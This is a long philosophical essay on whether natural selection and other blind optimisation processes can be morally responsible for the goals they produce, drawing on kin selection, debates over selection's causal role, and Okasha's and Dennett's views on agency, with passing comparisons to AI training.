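# Can natural selection and other blind optimisation processes be morally responsible for the goals they produce?

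## Moral responsibility and blind optimisation: the question and its terms

Parents generally favour their own children over strangers' children, and most people think they are right to. Part of the explanation for this preference is natural selection, the change a population undergoes because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Natural selection has no mind, yet it helped to shape this preference and much else that humans and other animals want. Can such a process be morally responsible, meaning open to praise or blame, for the goals it produces? A goal is an outcome that a creature or system is disposed to bring about across varied circumstances. For example, a parent who loses one way of feeding her child looks for another.

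Suppose a mother in a crowded clinic persuades the nurse to see her son before a sicker child she does not know. If the sicker child's father complains, he will complain to her, but she did not choose to love her son more than his daughter. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that natural selection helps to explain why we judge that we owe more to our own children than to complete strangers. The explanation draws on kin selection, in which a gene that makes its carriers help their relatives can spread because the relatives often carry copies of it.

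Street offers the evolutionary story as a hypothesis, warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation, and allows that culture and rational reflection have also shaped what people value. She also doubts that anyone inherits a full-fledged judgement such as "I owe him more". Our ancestors could instead have passed on a cruder, unreflective pull towards helping one's offspring, of the kind that a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Natural selection is therefore one of several sources of the mother's conduct.

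### Causal and moral responsibility

Suppose lightning sets fire to one barn and an arsonist sets fire to another. The lightning and the arsonist are each causally responsible for a fire, meaning that they brought it about, but only the arsonist is also morally responsible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility because the capacities that moral responsibility requires are different from the power to cause things. A young child can cause an outcome while lacking those capacities. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has them, but may still escape blame if they had no reason to expect it. Philosophers say that the adult has an excuse and that the child is exempt. If natural selection escapes blame, it is exempt like the child, because it lacks the required capacities.

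The usual analysis of moral responsibility has two conditions, control and knowledge. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the pair at the centre of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work and traces it back at least to Aristotle. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates both conditions with a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase. He had no control if a child running down the hall sent him stumbling, and he could not have known the vase was there if his host had just put it behind a door that he then opened. Either way, he helped cause the breakage but is not to blame for it.

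Philosophers have long disagreed about what control is. On one view, an agent has control only if it could have done otherwise. In Harry Frankfurt's counterexample, Jones does of his own accord what Black would otherwise have made him do. Jones had no alternative, but he still seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that control depends on whether the psychological mechanism behind the act responds to reasons, so that different reasons could have led to a different act.

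The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides the knowledge condition into four things a blameworthy agent may have to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it. Philosophers disagree most about moral significance. Some think she must believe the act is wrong, while others think she need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will hurt someone. The mother at the clinic may never think "this is wrong", but under the weaker requirement it is enough that she sees the other child is sicker and will now wait longer.

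Ignorance is not always an excuse. Someone who could and should have found out is often to blame for not knowing, like a driver who never has the steering checked. A storm cannot be negligent, because it could not have found anything out.

Goals are results, and responsibility for results usually derives from responsibility for something earlier. Carolina Sartorio, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, states the principle that an agent who is responsible for X is also responsible for what X causes, provided that the knowledge condition holds. The chain has to start with something for which the agent was already responsible, such as a dog breeder's decision to mate two particular animals. It is hard to see what the first link could be for natural selection.

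"Morally responsible" has more than one sense, too. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, separates three:

- Attributability: the act expresses who someone is, their character or values.
- Answerability: one can sensibly ask the person for their reasons.
- Accountability: others may fairly blame the person for it.

The mother's queue-jumping expresses what she cares about most, so it is attributable to her. The father can ask her why she did it, and she will have an answer. Whether he may fairly blame her also depends on other things, such as whether she had any idea how ill his daughter was. Duff uses "answerability" a little differently, for the opening stage of holding someone responsible. A driver who hits a parked car owes its owner an explanation even if the steering failed through no fault of the driver's, and a good explanation ends the matter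 before blame arises.

The causal and moral senses of "attributable" are easy to confuse when discussing natural selection. When biologists attribute the long legs of wolves to natural selection, they mean that it caused them. In the moral sense, an act is attributable to someone because it reveals what that person values, so natural selection would need to have values for anything to be attributable to it in this sense.

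Philosophers also disagree about how these senses fit together. Gary Watson, who distinguished attributability from accountability, thought that blame, unlike attribution, raises questions of fairness. On his view, it may be unfair to blame someone whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards in question. T. M. Scanlon and other "attributionists" reply that attributability is enough for blame, even when the wrongdoer could not have been expected to see the wrong. If they are right, a lack of moral understanding does not by itself clear anyone of blame. An attributionist who wanted to clear natural selection would have to argue instead that it makes no judgements that its products could express.

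### Natural selection and the absence of a chooser

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, states them, they come to this:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
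2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (heritability).

Fitness here is a variant's expected reproductive success. One of Darwin's examples illustrates the conditions. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and the long-legged ones catch more prey and therefore leave more young. The young inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads over many generations.

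The conditions are very general. They do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, or even scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in surplus broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied RNA molecules with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants copied faster and took over. One mutant was resistant to a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

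The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews counterexamples that philosophers have found to the three conditions. If two variants leave equal numbers of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the population will change. Other populations arguably meet the conditions without changing. These cases matter for the exact scope of evolutionary theory but make little difference to the question of moral responsibility.

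It does matter whether the selector has a mind. The molecules in Spiegelman's test tubes had no minds, but the experimenters who chose the chemical did. Lewontin's conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* points out that the conditions still hold when intelligent agents set every criterion of selection, as when people breed dogs for meekness. *Artificial vs. Natural Selection*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, likewise treats the two as forms of one process, differing only in whether humans impose the differences in reproductive success.

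That may be the right view for biology, but in ethics the one remaining difference could decide who is to blame. So "natural selection" needs a fourth condition here, that no mind represents the endpoint. Nobody has the resulting creature or trait in view and selects towards it. In *The Selective Universe*, the philosopher Colin McGinn similarly reserves "intentional selection" for cases of decision and foresight, and regards natural selection as only analogous to them. A commentary from ProSocial World makes the point with an older pair of terms. Human decisions are teleological, meaning that they have a purpose, while natural selection is teleonomic, meaning that it only appears to have one.

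A drawback of the fourth condition is that it makes "natural selection has no endpoint in view" true by definition. The factual question is then whether the process that shaped human preferences was natural selection in this sense. Biology gives no reason to doubt that it was, but someone who believes that God steered evolution towards human beings would doubt it, and would have another candidate for blame or thanks. There are also borderline cases. In what Darwin called "unconscious selection", people favour certain animals without setting out to produce a new breed, so minds are involved but none of them represents the endpoint.

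### Optimisation processes and who sets the measure

An optimisation process repeatedly keeps or strengthens variants that score higher on some measure, whether or not anyone chose the measure. A blind process, such as natural selection, is an optimisation process with no beliefs, intentions or foresight of its own.

Other definitions are narrower. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes the ordinary mathematical usage, in which optimisation begins with defining a problem and an objective function, the quantity to maximise or minimise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities using an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.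 Natural selection is a doubtful case under that definition, since nothing in nature seems to represent fitness. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser, but as an analogy that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny. The definition on the discussion site LessWrong is closer to the broad one. It covers any process that systematically finds better solutions than the ones before, and the site gives natural selection as the example.

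There is a mathematical reason for preferring the broad definition. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of change, in natural selection and in most learning algorithms alike, as

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\bar{\theta}$ is the average value of some traits or parameters. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance against those traits. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the step, and in a biological population it is the amount of variation. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes to the values themselves, such as imperfect inheritance, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise.

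Suppose that half the birds in a population make one feeding trip an hour to the nest and half make three, for an average of two. The one-trip birds leave 0.8 times the average number of offspring, the three-trip birds leave 1.2 times the average, and the chicks take after their parents exactly. The next generation is then 40 per cent one-trip birds and 60 per cent three-trip birds, and averages 2.2 trips. The formula gives the same rise of 0.2, which is the variance (1) multiplied by the increase in fitness per extra trip (0.2). Lewontin's conditions correspond to the terms. Without variation $\mathbf{M}$ is zero, and without differences in fitness $\mathbf{f}$ is zero. If the chicks did not resemble their parents and averaged two trips, $\mathbf{b}$ would be −0.2 and would cancel the gain.

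The same formula fits training, which adjusts an AI system step by step so that it scores better on an objective its developers chose. A single set of parameters replaces the population, and the slope is that of the developers' objective. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so the two processes can both fit it and still differ in other ways. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution is a bad analogy for how AI systems gain capabilities, partly because most of what animals learn in their lifetimes dies with them.

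The formula also applies regardless of where the measure came from. In training, people specify the measure. The algorithm that adjusts the parameters is as blind as natural selection, but the people who use it are not. No one specified fitness; which birds leave more young depends on the food supply, the weather and the local predators. The measure does not determine what goals the product will have in either case. Hubinger and colleagues observe that humans tend not to care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children.

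The main argument against holding natural selection morally responsible for the goals it produces is that moral responsibility requires the ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them, and natural selection can do neither.

If the argument is sound, the process is not morally responsible, but responsibility might still lie with the creature it made or with anyone who set it going. The creature here is the mother, who can recognise moral considerations. There may be no one who set the process going in her case, but a guard dog that bites a child has a breeder, and a trained AI system has developers.

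## Production: whether natural selection causes a creature's goals

Something can be morally responsible only for what it helped to cause. If natural selection did not help make the mother at the clinic favour her son, it cannot be to blame for that, and we need not ask whether it understands right and wrong. Biologists have a detailed account of how selection produces partiality towards kin, but some philosophers doubt that selection, as biologists describe it, causes anyone's goals.

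### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a tendency to help relatives will spread. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, puts the rule in words: selection favours help if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the coefficient of relationship, exceeds the cost to the helper. In symbols,

$$rb > c$$

The benefit $b$ is how much the help increases the relative's expected number of offspring, and the cost $c$ is how much it reduces the helper's. The coefficient $r$ is the probability that a gene picked at random from the helper is also present in the relative because of their shared ancestry. It is 0.5 between parent and child, since a child gets half her genes from each parent. It is also 0.5 between full siblings, and 0.25 between an aunt and her nephew.

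Suppose a gene makes its carriers help a relative whenever this leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the relative with 3 more. A full sibling has a 50% chance of carrying the gene too, so the 3 extra offspring count for 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That is more than the 1 the helper loses, so a gene for helping siblings spreads. For a nephew, the extra offspring count for 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so a gene for helping nephews on these terms dies out. The nephew would have to gain more than 4 offspring before selection favoured helping him.

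The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives a version for a population whose members interact in pairs. Altruists give up some fitness to raise their partner's, and selfish individuals do not. Let everyone start with fitness $x$. An altruist pays $c$ and receives $b$ if its partner is also an altruist, which happens with probability $p_A$, so it averages $x - c + bp_A$. A selfish individual pays nothing and has an altruistic partner with probability $p_S$, so it averages $x + bp_S$. Altruists therefore do better when

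$$p_A - p_S > \frac{c}{b}$$

The left-hand side is Sober's $r$. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, $r$ must exceed one third, so the condition holds for siblings but not for nephews, as before. Kinship matters here because it is a reliable way for helpers to end up helping other helpers.

Alarm calls in the squirrel family fit the rule. A caller may draw the predator's attention to itself, while a silent neighbour benefits from the warning without that risk, so a tendency to call for the good of the group should disappear. In the field studies that Williams cites, most callers were of the ages and sexes most likely to have close kin nearby, and animals were more likely to call when relatives with a coefficient of relatedness of at least 0.25 were present.

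Relatedness is only one factor. The mother's brother is as closely related to her as her son is, but she would probably be less willing to jump the queue for him. Williams points out that the same help can do more for a relative who has more reproduction ahead, and that animals may have better evidence of who their offspring are than of who their siblings are.

### Wanting to help kin without wanting fitness

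Williams, who condemned natural selection on moral grounds, stresses that Hamilton's rule can apply to animals that simply react to cues and know nothing of coefficients of relatedness. For example, a male bird feeds the hatchlings in his nest, though some may not be his because mates are sometimes unfaithful and other birds sometimes lay in the nest. Williams would expect the male's behaviour to reflect how closely males in his position have, on average, been related to their nestlings in the recent past.

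A warbler with a cuckoo chick in its nest keeps feeding the chick, although this does nothing for the warbler's genes. Adoptive parents know that their child does not carry their genes, but they love the child and want the child to do well. Their care can't be a mistaken attempt to spread their genes, though the warbler's might be.

Selection produced this kind of goal, rather than a desire for fitness, for at least two reasons. To act on a desire for fitness, our ancestors would have needed the concept of fitness and some way of telling which actions would lead to more great-grandchildren. They could feel a pull towards a crying infant without either. That pull would also have been useful as soon as it appeared, which matters because, as Yudkowsky's *The Wonder of Evolution* explains, complex adaptations build up from parts that each spread because they were already useful.

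So the mother's goal differs from the measure selection worked on. Selection could still have caused her goal, since a cause does not have to share an aim with its effect, or have any aim.

### Populations and individuals

Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that selection can explain why a population contains a trait but not why a particular individual has it. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* illustrates the idea with a woman whose partners have all had blue eyes. Her taste explains why all of them are blue-eyed rather than brown-eyed, but not why Thom, one of the partners, has blue eyes.

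The claim that natural selection causes a creature's goals is easy to overstate. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, frames the question as why this organism has the trait rather than the same organism lacking it. Sober imagines a family tree in which each organism has one parent. One organism has trait G and leaves two offspring, and another has trait B and leaves none. Selection for G explains the difference in the number of offspring. But if selection had favoured B, the two offspring with G would either never have existed or still have had G, so they would not have had B in either case.

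Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative, so earlier selection affects which traits can arise later. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* sets out her argument with an imaginary species whose genes changed from A1, B1, C1 to A2, B2, C2. Each new gene spread to the whole species before the next mutation occurred, and the three together produce a trait T. If only one organism in a thousand had carried A2, a random B2 mutation would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in an organism with A2. Once every organism had A2, the mutation was certain to occur in one that carried it. On Neander's view, a full explanation of why a present-day individual has T therefore includes the selection that spread the earlier genes.

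Sober's defenders accept the biology but answer that selection has changed which individuals come to exist. If history had gone differently, they say, the organisms without T would have been different individuals, not these same ones. They usually rely on the principle that an organism could not have had different parents. Helgeson argues that Neander's side needs a principle of its own. When a runner says "if I had trained harder, I would have finished", we know who would have finished, because the imagined runner shares a past with the real one. The clinic mother shares no past with any woman who might have lived if selection had gone differently a hundred thousand years ago, so it is unclear what would make any of those women the same person as her.

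Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, attacks Sober's test instead. In one example, a traveller cannot get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Removing only one obstacle would not have got him there, so by Sober's test neither explains why he is stuck. Birch finds the same pattern in a dark moth whose parents carried a gene for dark colouring. If they had carried the gene for pale colouring, predators would have eaten them before they bred, and the moth would not have existed. The test then absurdly implies that the parents' genes do not help to explain why the moth is dark.

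Birch prefers to start from the most plausible story in which the individual has a different trait, and ask what would have had to differ. For a stick-shaped insect to have been leaf-shaped, both the mutations and the selection pressures would have had to differ, so selection is part of the explanation. This seems right about explanation, but Birch does not say what would make the leaf-shaped insect the same insect as the stick-shaped one, so Helgeson's question remains.

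In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng holds that the two sides are largely answering different questions, both legitimate. Cheng also argues that Sober's claim has exceptions, such as the transfer of genes between living organisms. A bacterium can pick up a resistance gene from a neighbour, and if selection had not made that gene common, the same bacterium might have lacked it. This raises no puzzle about identity, because the bacterium existed before it acquired the gene.

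Human parents do not get their love of their children in this way, so the exception does not settle the mother's case. That may not matter much. The father of the sicker child is worse off because a mother who favours her own son was ahead of him in the queue. Selection helps to explain that even if Sober is right, since it explains why the clinic contains such mothers rather than more impartial people. Sober's argument applies equally to a breeder who produces a fierce guard dog by mating fierce parents. Perhaps this very dog could not have been gentle, but the breeder still caused there to be a fierce dog in the yard, and nobody would accept Sober's argument as an excuse.

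### Whether selection is a cause or a summary

A different objection is that selection does not cause anything, even in populations. "Statisticalists" such as Mohan Matthen, André Ariew and Denis Walsh hold that selection, as population genetics describes it, is a summary of births and deaths. Their opponents, the "causalists", hold that selection is a cause of evolutionary change.

Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017), in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, compare selection to diffusion. A drop of purple dye in water spreads until the water is evenly pink, although no force pushes the dye outwards. Each molecule moves at random, and more leave the crowded region than enter it because more are there to begin with. In the same way, some traits become more common because organisms are born, breed and die from various causes, and selection need not act on the population as a further cause.

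They also argue that whether a population is undergoing selection depends on the model one chooses. In their example, ten organisms do best in warm years and ten in cool years. Each leaves 6 offspring in a year that suits it and 4 in a year that does not. After six warm years and two cool ones, the warm type outnumbers the cool type by about five to one. This looks like selection if each year is considered separately, because the two types always differed in fitness. But if warm and cool years are equally common in the long run, the types are equally fit on average, and the warm type's lead is "drift", a chance departure from the expected result.

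If there is no fact about whether selection occurred, it is hard to see how selection could be responsible for the outcome. But under either description, the warm type became more common because warmth helped it to breed, so the example is less of a problem than it seems. Walsh and colleagues do not deny that evolutionary change has such causes. They accept that Darwin's own theory is causal, since it holds that individuals succeed or fail because of what they are like. Their thesis concerns only the later mathematical models.

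Causalists think that the models are causal too. Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, grants that some of the central equations are true by algebra alone. One is the Price equation, in its simple form:

$$\Delta\bar{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, W)}{\bar{W}}$$

The change in the average trait $\bar{Z}$ equals the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring $W$, divided by the average number of offspring. For the birds that made one or three feeding trips an hour, this equation gives the same rise of 0.2 trips. It would also give that rise if the extra trips were useless and the chicks survived because the gene behind the trips also gave them warmer down, so the equation can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

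Otsuka shows that other standard equations follow from explicitly causal assumptions. With several genes affecting a trait, and the trait affecting the number of offspring, the change is

$$\Delta\bar{Z} = \frac{\beta}{\bar{W}}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

Here $X_i$ is the $i$th gene variant, $\alpha_i$ is its effect on the trait, and $\beta$ is the trait's effect on the number of offspring. If feeding trips don't affect how many chicks survive, $\beta$ is zero and the model predicts no change by this route.

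An intervention can test for such an effect. Clatterbuck (2022), in *Darwin's Causal Argument Against Creationism*, describes an intervention as a change to one thing, made so that anything else that changes does so because of it. To find out whether a drug is lethal, for example, one should not deliver it by shotgun, since the shot itself could kill. With the birds, one would get the one-trip parents to make three trips, change nothing else, and count the surviving chicks.

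The dispute is partly about what a cause is. Clatterbuck contrasts accounts on which a cause produces its effect through a mechanism or a power with accounts on which causation consists in regular patterns, such as correlations. The comparison with diffusion is most persuasive on the first kind of account, since foxes and hunger, rather than selection, do the killing. On the second kind, selection may count as a cause if the traits of later generations depend on which traits helped earlier generations to breed.

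Both sides can agree that ancestors who cared for their children had more surviving children as a result, and that this is part of why parents today care for theirs. They disagree about whether natural selection is a further cause or only the sum of many such events. The dispute matters to anyone who thinks selection is an agent, because a sum of events could not be one.

### Selection of and selection for

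The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini raised a problem about traits that always occur together. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals with such hearts have survived, but was there selection for the pumping or for the noise? In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Fodor traces the difficulty to an ambiguity. Individual creatures live, struggle and die, but the theory of natural selection is supposed to explain the evolution of traits.

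Sober's reply to an earlier paper of Fodor's lays out the argument roughly as follows:

1. To explain why creatures have the traits they do, the theory must say which traits there was selection for.
2. When two traits always occur together, the same creatures have both, so facts about which creatures survived do not settle which trait it was.
3. A breeder could settle it by having one of the traits in mind, but nature has no mind.
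4. Laws about which traits are fitter could also settle it, but there are none. Being big is better for some creatures and being small is better for others.
5. So there is no fact about which trait there was selection for.

If this is right, there may be no fact about whether selection was for helping one's young or for something that always went with it, such as the effort of flying to and from the nest.

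Sober answers by distinguishing selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. His best-known illustration is a toy containing balls of several sizes and colours, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of platforms with holes that are wide at the top and narrow at the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are black, there is selection of black balls but selection for small ones, because the balls get through the holes by being small, without any intention on the toy's part.

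Hearts work the same way. Sober explains in a later reply that the pumping causes an animal's survival, while the noise is merely correlated with it. An animal would survive with a silent heart that pumped blood, but not with a noisy one that didn't.

Fodor accepted that a sorting machine of this kind selects for shape rather than colour, because of how it is built. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not also determine which trait is selected for. He also thinks that Fodor looked for the wrong kind of law. "Big is fitter than small" leaves out the environment, but once the environment is specified, biologists have many general results. Hamilton's rule, for example, gives the conditions under which helping spreads. Sober adds that if Fodor were right, no insect population could ever have undergone selection for resistance to DDT, which is reason enough to reject one of his premises.

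This answers step 3 and the worry that only a mind could select for one trait over another. It does not show what a creature's goal is. Warblers may have been selected for feeding their own chicks, because that spread their genes, yet a warbler's goal may be to feed whatever is begging in its nest. To find out, we have to see what the warbler does when the chick begging in its nest is not its own, as happens when a cuckoo hatches there.

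Selection can also be causally responsible for goals that were not themselves selected for. Suppose tenderness towards puppies came as a by-product of tenderness towards babies and never helped anyone have more children. Selection for tenderness towards babies would still have spread tenderness towards puppies.

### The causal responsibility that survives

Natural selection is causally responsible for the mother's partiality in roughly the way a long wet spell is responsible for a flood. It is only one contributor, and it worked by making people like her more common. This causal role is enough to raise the question of moral responsibility, and to give her conduct a history that someone might regret or be glad of.

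Anyone who thinks that selection acts, and so might be responsible for what it does, must hold that selection is more than the births and deaths. If the mother complained that selection had given her the wrong goals, she would need a reply to Sober, because she would be assuming that she could have existed with better ones. The argument that selection lacks moral understanding depends on neither assumption, and it applies even if selection caused every goal that anyone has.

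## Agency: whether natural selection counts as an agent

A cause need not be an agent. Lightning can burn down a barn, for example, but it is not an agent. An agent acts on its own representations and aims, and a representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it and guides behaviour. Few people would explicitly say that natural selection fits this description, but biologists often write as if organisms, genes and evolution itself had plans, and some philosophers defend this way of writing. We also blame companies, which have no brains, so the lack of a brain would not rule out blaming natural selection if it resembled a company closely enough.

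### Organisms and "Mother Nature"

A biologist asked why female rats kill their malformed pups may answer that the rats know the pups will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them. As Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), this need not be a claim about the rats' mental states. The biologist is describing the evolutionary function of the behaviour as the rats' goal.

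In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) defines the term as modelling something as if it made a choice in order to achieve a goal. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of agential thinking. In one, biologists treat a product of evolution as the agent, usually an organism such as the rat. In the other, they treat the process of natural selection as the agent, as when they write that Mother Nature chooses the best traits and discards the rest.

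Okasha regards organisms as much better candidates for agency than natural selection. Wilson's review of Okasha's book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, lists three facts that can justify treating something as an agent: its behaviour is goal-directed, it responds flexibly to its surroundings, and it has traits that evolved because they were useful. All three are often true of organisms. The evolutionary process is not directed at any goal, although Okasha stresses that its products can be.

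An organism must also have what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness. He describes two animals that partly lack it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome whose genes destroy sperm carrying a Y. These males make far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome. An ant with a liver fluke inside it climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant gains nothing, so a biologist who assumed that everything it does serves its own fitness could not explain the behaviour.

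Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and we still call them agents, so some conflict inside a fly should not disqualify it from being one. He adds that, with a little ingenuity, we can usually still describe the organism as an agent. For example, some flowering plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, and we can say that the plant "tolerates" these genes.

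Natural selection is far less unified than the fly. It favoured both the genes that help the fly make sperm and the genes that destroy much of that sperm. Between species, it makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes. Explaining these opposed results by saying that selection aims at competition would not help anyone predict what evolves next.

It is also hard to find a goal that selection reliably promotes, since selection can lower even fitness, the obvious candidate. Suppose that the altruists and selfish individuals in Sober's model pair off at random, so that both are equally likely to have an altruistic partner. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, selfish individuals do better than altruists by 1 on average, and selfishness spreads. Each individual's fitness falls from $x - 1 + 3 = x + 2$ when everyone is an altruist to $x$ when everyone is selfish.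 This fits the conclusion that Wilson reports from Okasha's book, that no theory justifies the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness.

A defender could reply that Mother Nature's goal is relative rather than absolute fitness, and that selfish individuals are always fitter than their rivals. But this supposed goal only restates the rule that variants with more offspring become more common. If restating a process's rule were enough to give it a goal, any process could have one.

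Some definitions of agency are broader. *Mind Everywhere* counts any system that can promote its goals as an agent, including cells and social groups, and follows the psychologist William James in treating intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. Sight is not a goal of natural selection, since populations that move into dark caves often lose their eyes. The repeated evolution of eyes by different routes is therefore not intelligence in James's sense, though it may look like it.

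In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. It is a candidate if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being put down at random within its normal environment. A honey-bee colony passes, as beekeepers who move their hives know. A human gene fails, because a cell copies it only if it sits in the right place among other DNA. The test cannot be applied to natural selection, because there is nothing to move. One could move the population undergoing selection, but that would test the population instead.

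Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice. When Godfrey-Smith warned that all talk of agents in evolution was a trap, Dennett complained that he had given no examples of anyone falling into it. Bourrat and Barron supply one. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and this concealed how much the workers collectively control her. Their example concerns bees, but someone who thinks of Mother Nature as an agent could make a similar mistake about blame.

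### Reasons that nobody has

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer than most to calling natural selection an agent. He held that the best way to predict a thing's behaviour is often to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. He called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but it is much easier to predict them by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules.

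Okasha summarises Dennett as holding that it is a mistake to ask whether a computer *really* has beliefs, and that we can ask only whether it is useful to treat it as having them. Treating it this way is an example of what Dennett calls the intentional stance. If this stance were the best way to understand natural selection, Dennett would have no deeper test of agency that could rule natural selection out.

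Dennett, in *Darwin’s “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”* (2009), compares the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds in water with the lobster traps that people build. There are good reasons for the shape of each device, and the reasons are strikingly similar. People have understood and discussed most of the reasons for the lobster trap. But according to Dennett, the reasons for the sieve were not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of natural selection. He calls such reasons "free-floating rationales".

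A cuckoo chick also acts on a reason it doesn't need to understand. It pushes the warbler's eggs out of the nest and then gets all the food. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, and the predator follows them away from the chicks. Von Bülow's *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances* (2014) quotes a passage in which Dennett asks who recognised the reason for this trick, if the bird did not. Dennett answers that Mother Nature did, and adds, "That is to say: nobody."

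So Dennett's own view gives little support to anyone who wants to blame natural selection, though it does show why doing so is so tempting. There is a real reason why the cuckoo chick kills its rivals, and it sounds like someone's motive. But when we hold a person answerable, we ask for *their* reasons. With the chick's behaviour there is nobody to ask, and we have to work out the reason ourselves, as we might work out why a river bends.

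Another of Dennett's claims might seem to support counting natural selection as an agent. Many philosophers think that a shopping list is about milk only because its writer was thinking of milk, whereas the writer's thought is about milk in its own right. Dennett argues that because natural selection produced us, what our thoughts are about derives from it in much the way that what the list is about derives from us. On his view, if anything has the capacity to be about something without getting that capacity from elsewhere, natural selection does.

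Even if Dennett is right, there is reason to doubt that the mother at the clinic is carrying out an instruction from natural selection. An instruction normally comes from someone who represents what they want done, and Dennett describes natural selection as blind and as representing nothing. Von Bülow does not see why our thoughts would have to get their content from something that already had content. On his view, their content can be original even though a mindless process produced us.

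### Mother Nature's beliefs and purposes

Von Bülow tests Dennett's proposal on an example. Suppose that in some population, better eyesight helps animals survive and so reproduce. We could say that Mother Nature wants the animals to reproduce, believes that good eyesight will help, and therefore chooses good eyesight. If the animals live in a dark cave, we could say she believes the resources would be better used for something else.

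If we attribute beliefs to natural selection about which traits help, its settled beliefs are always true. In a small group, the animals with better eyesight could easily all die in lightning strikes while the others thrive, and we might call this a false hunch. But over many generations in a large population, this is so unlikely that we would sooner suspect the gene for good eyesight of somehow attracting lightning. We therefore never need to say that natural selection chose a trait because it mistakenly thought the trait would help. We can just say that the trait helped, so the supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation.

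A mother may push to the front of a queue because she thinks her son has meningitis, when he has a cold. The cold does not explain what she did, so we have to mention her belief. Representations such as this belief let us explain behaviour that the facts alone do not explain, but we never need them to explain what natural selection does.

Von Bülow's argument does not quite hold for small populations, where drift often eliminates a useful trait, but a belief explains that no better than luck does. Desmond and Huneman offer a general test for such cases. Talk of agency is dispensable if we can replace it without losing explanatory power. Von Bülow proposes replacing it with what he calls the selection stance, in which we regard a process as filtering things for some quality, without assuming that anyone chose the quality or that the filter has a design.

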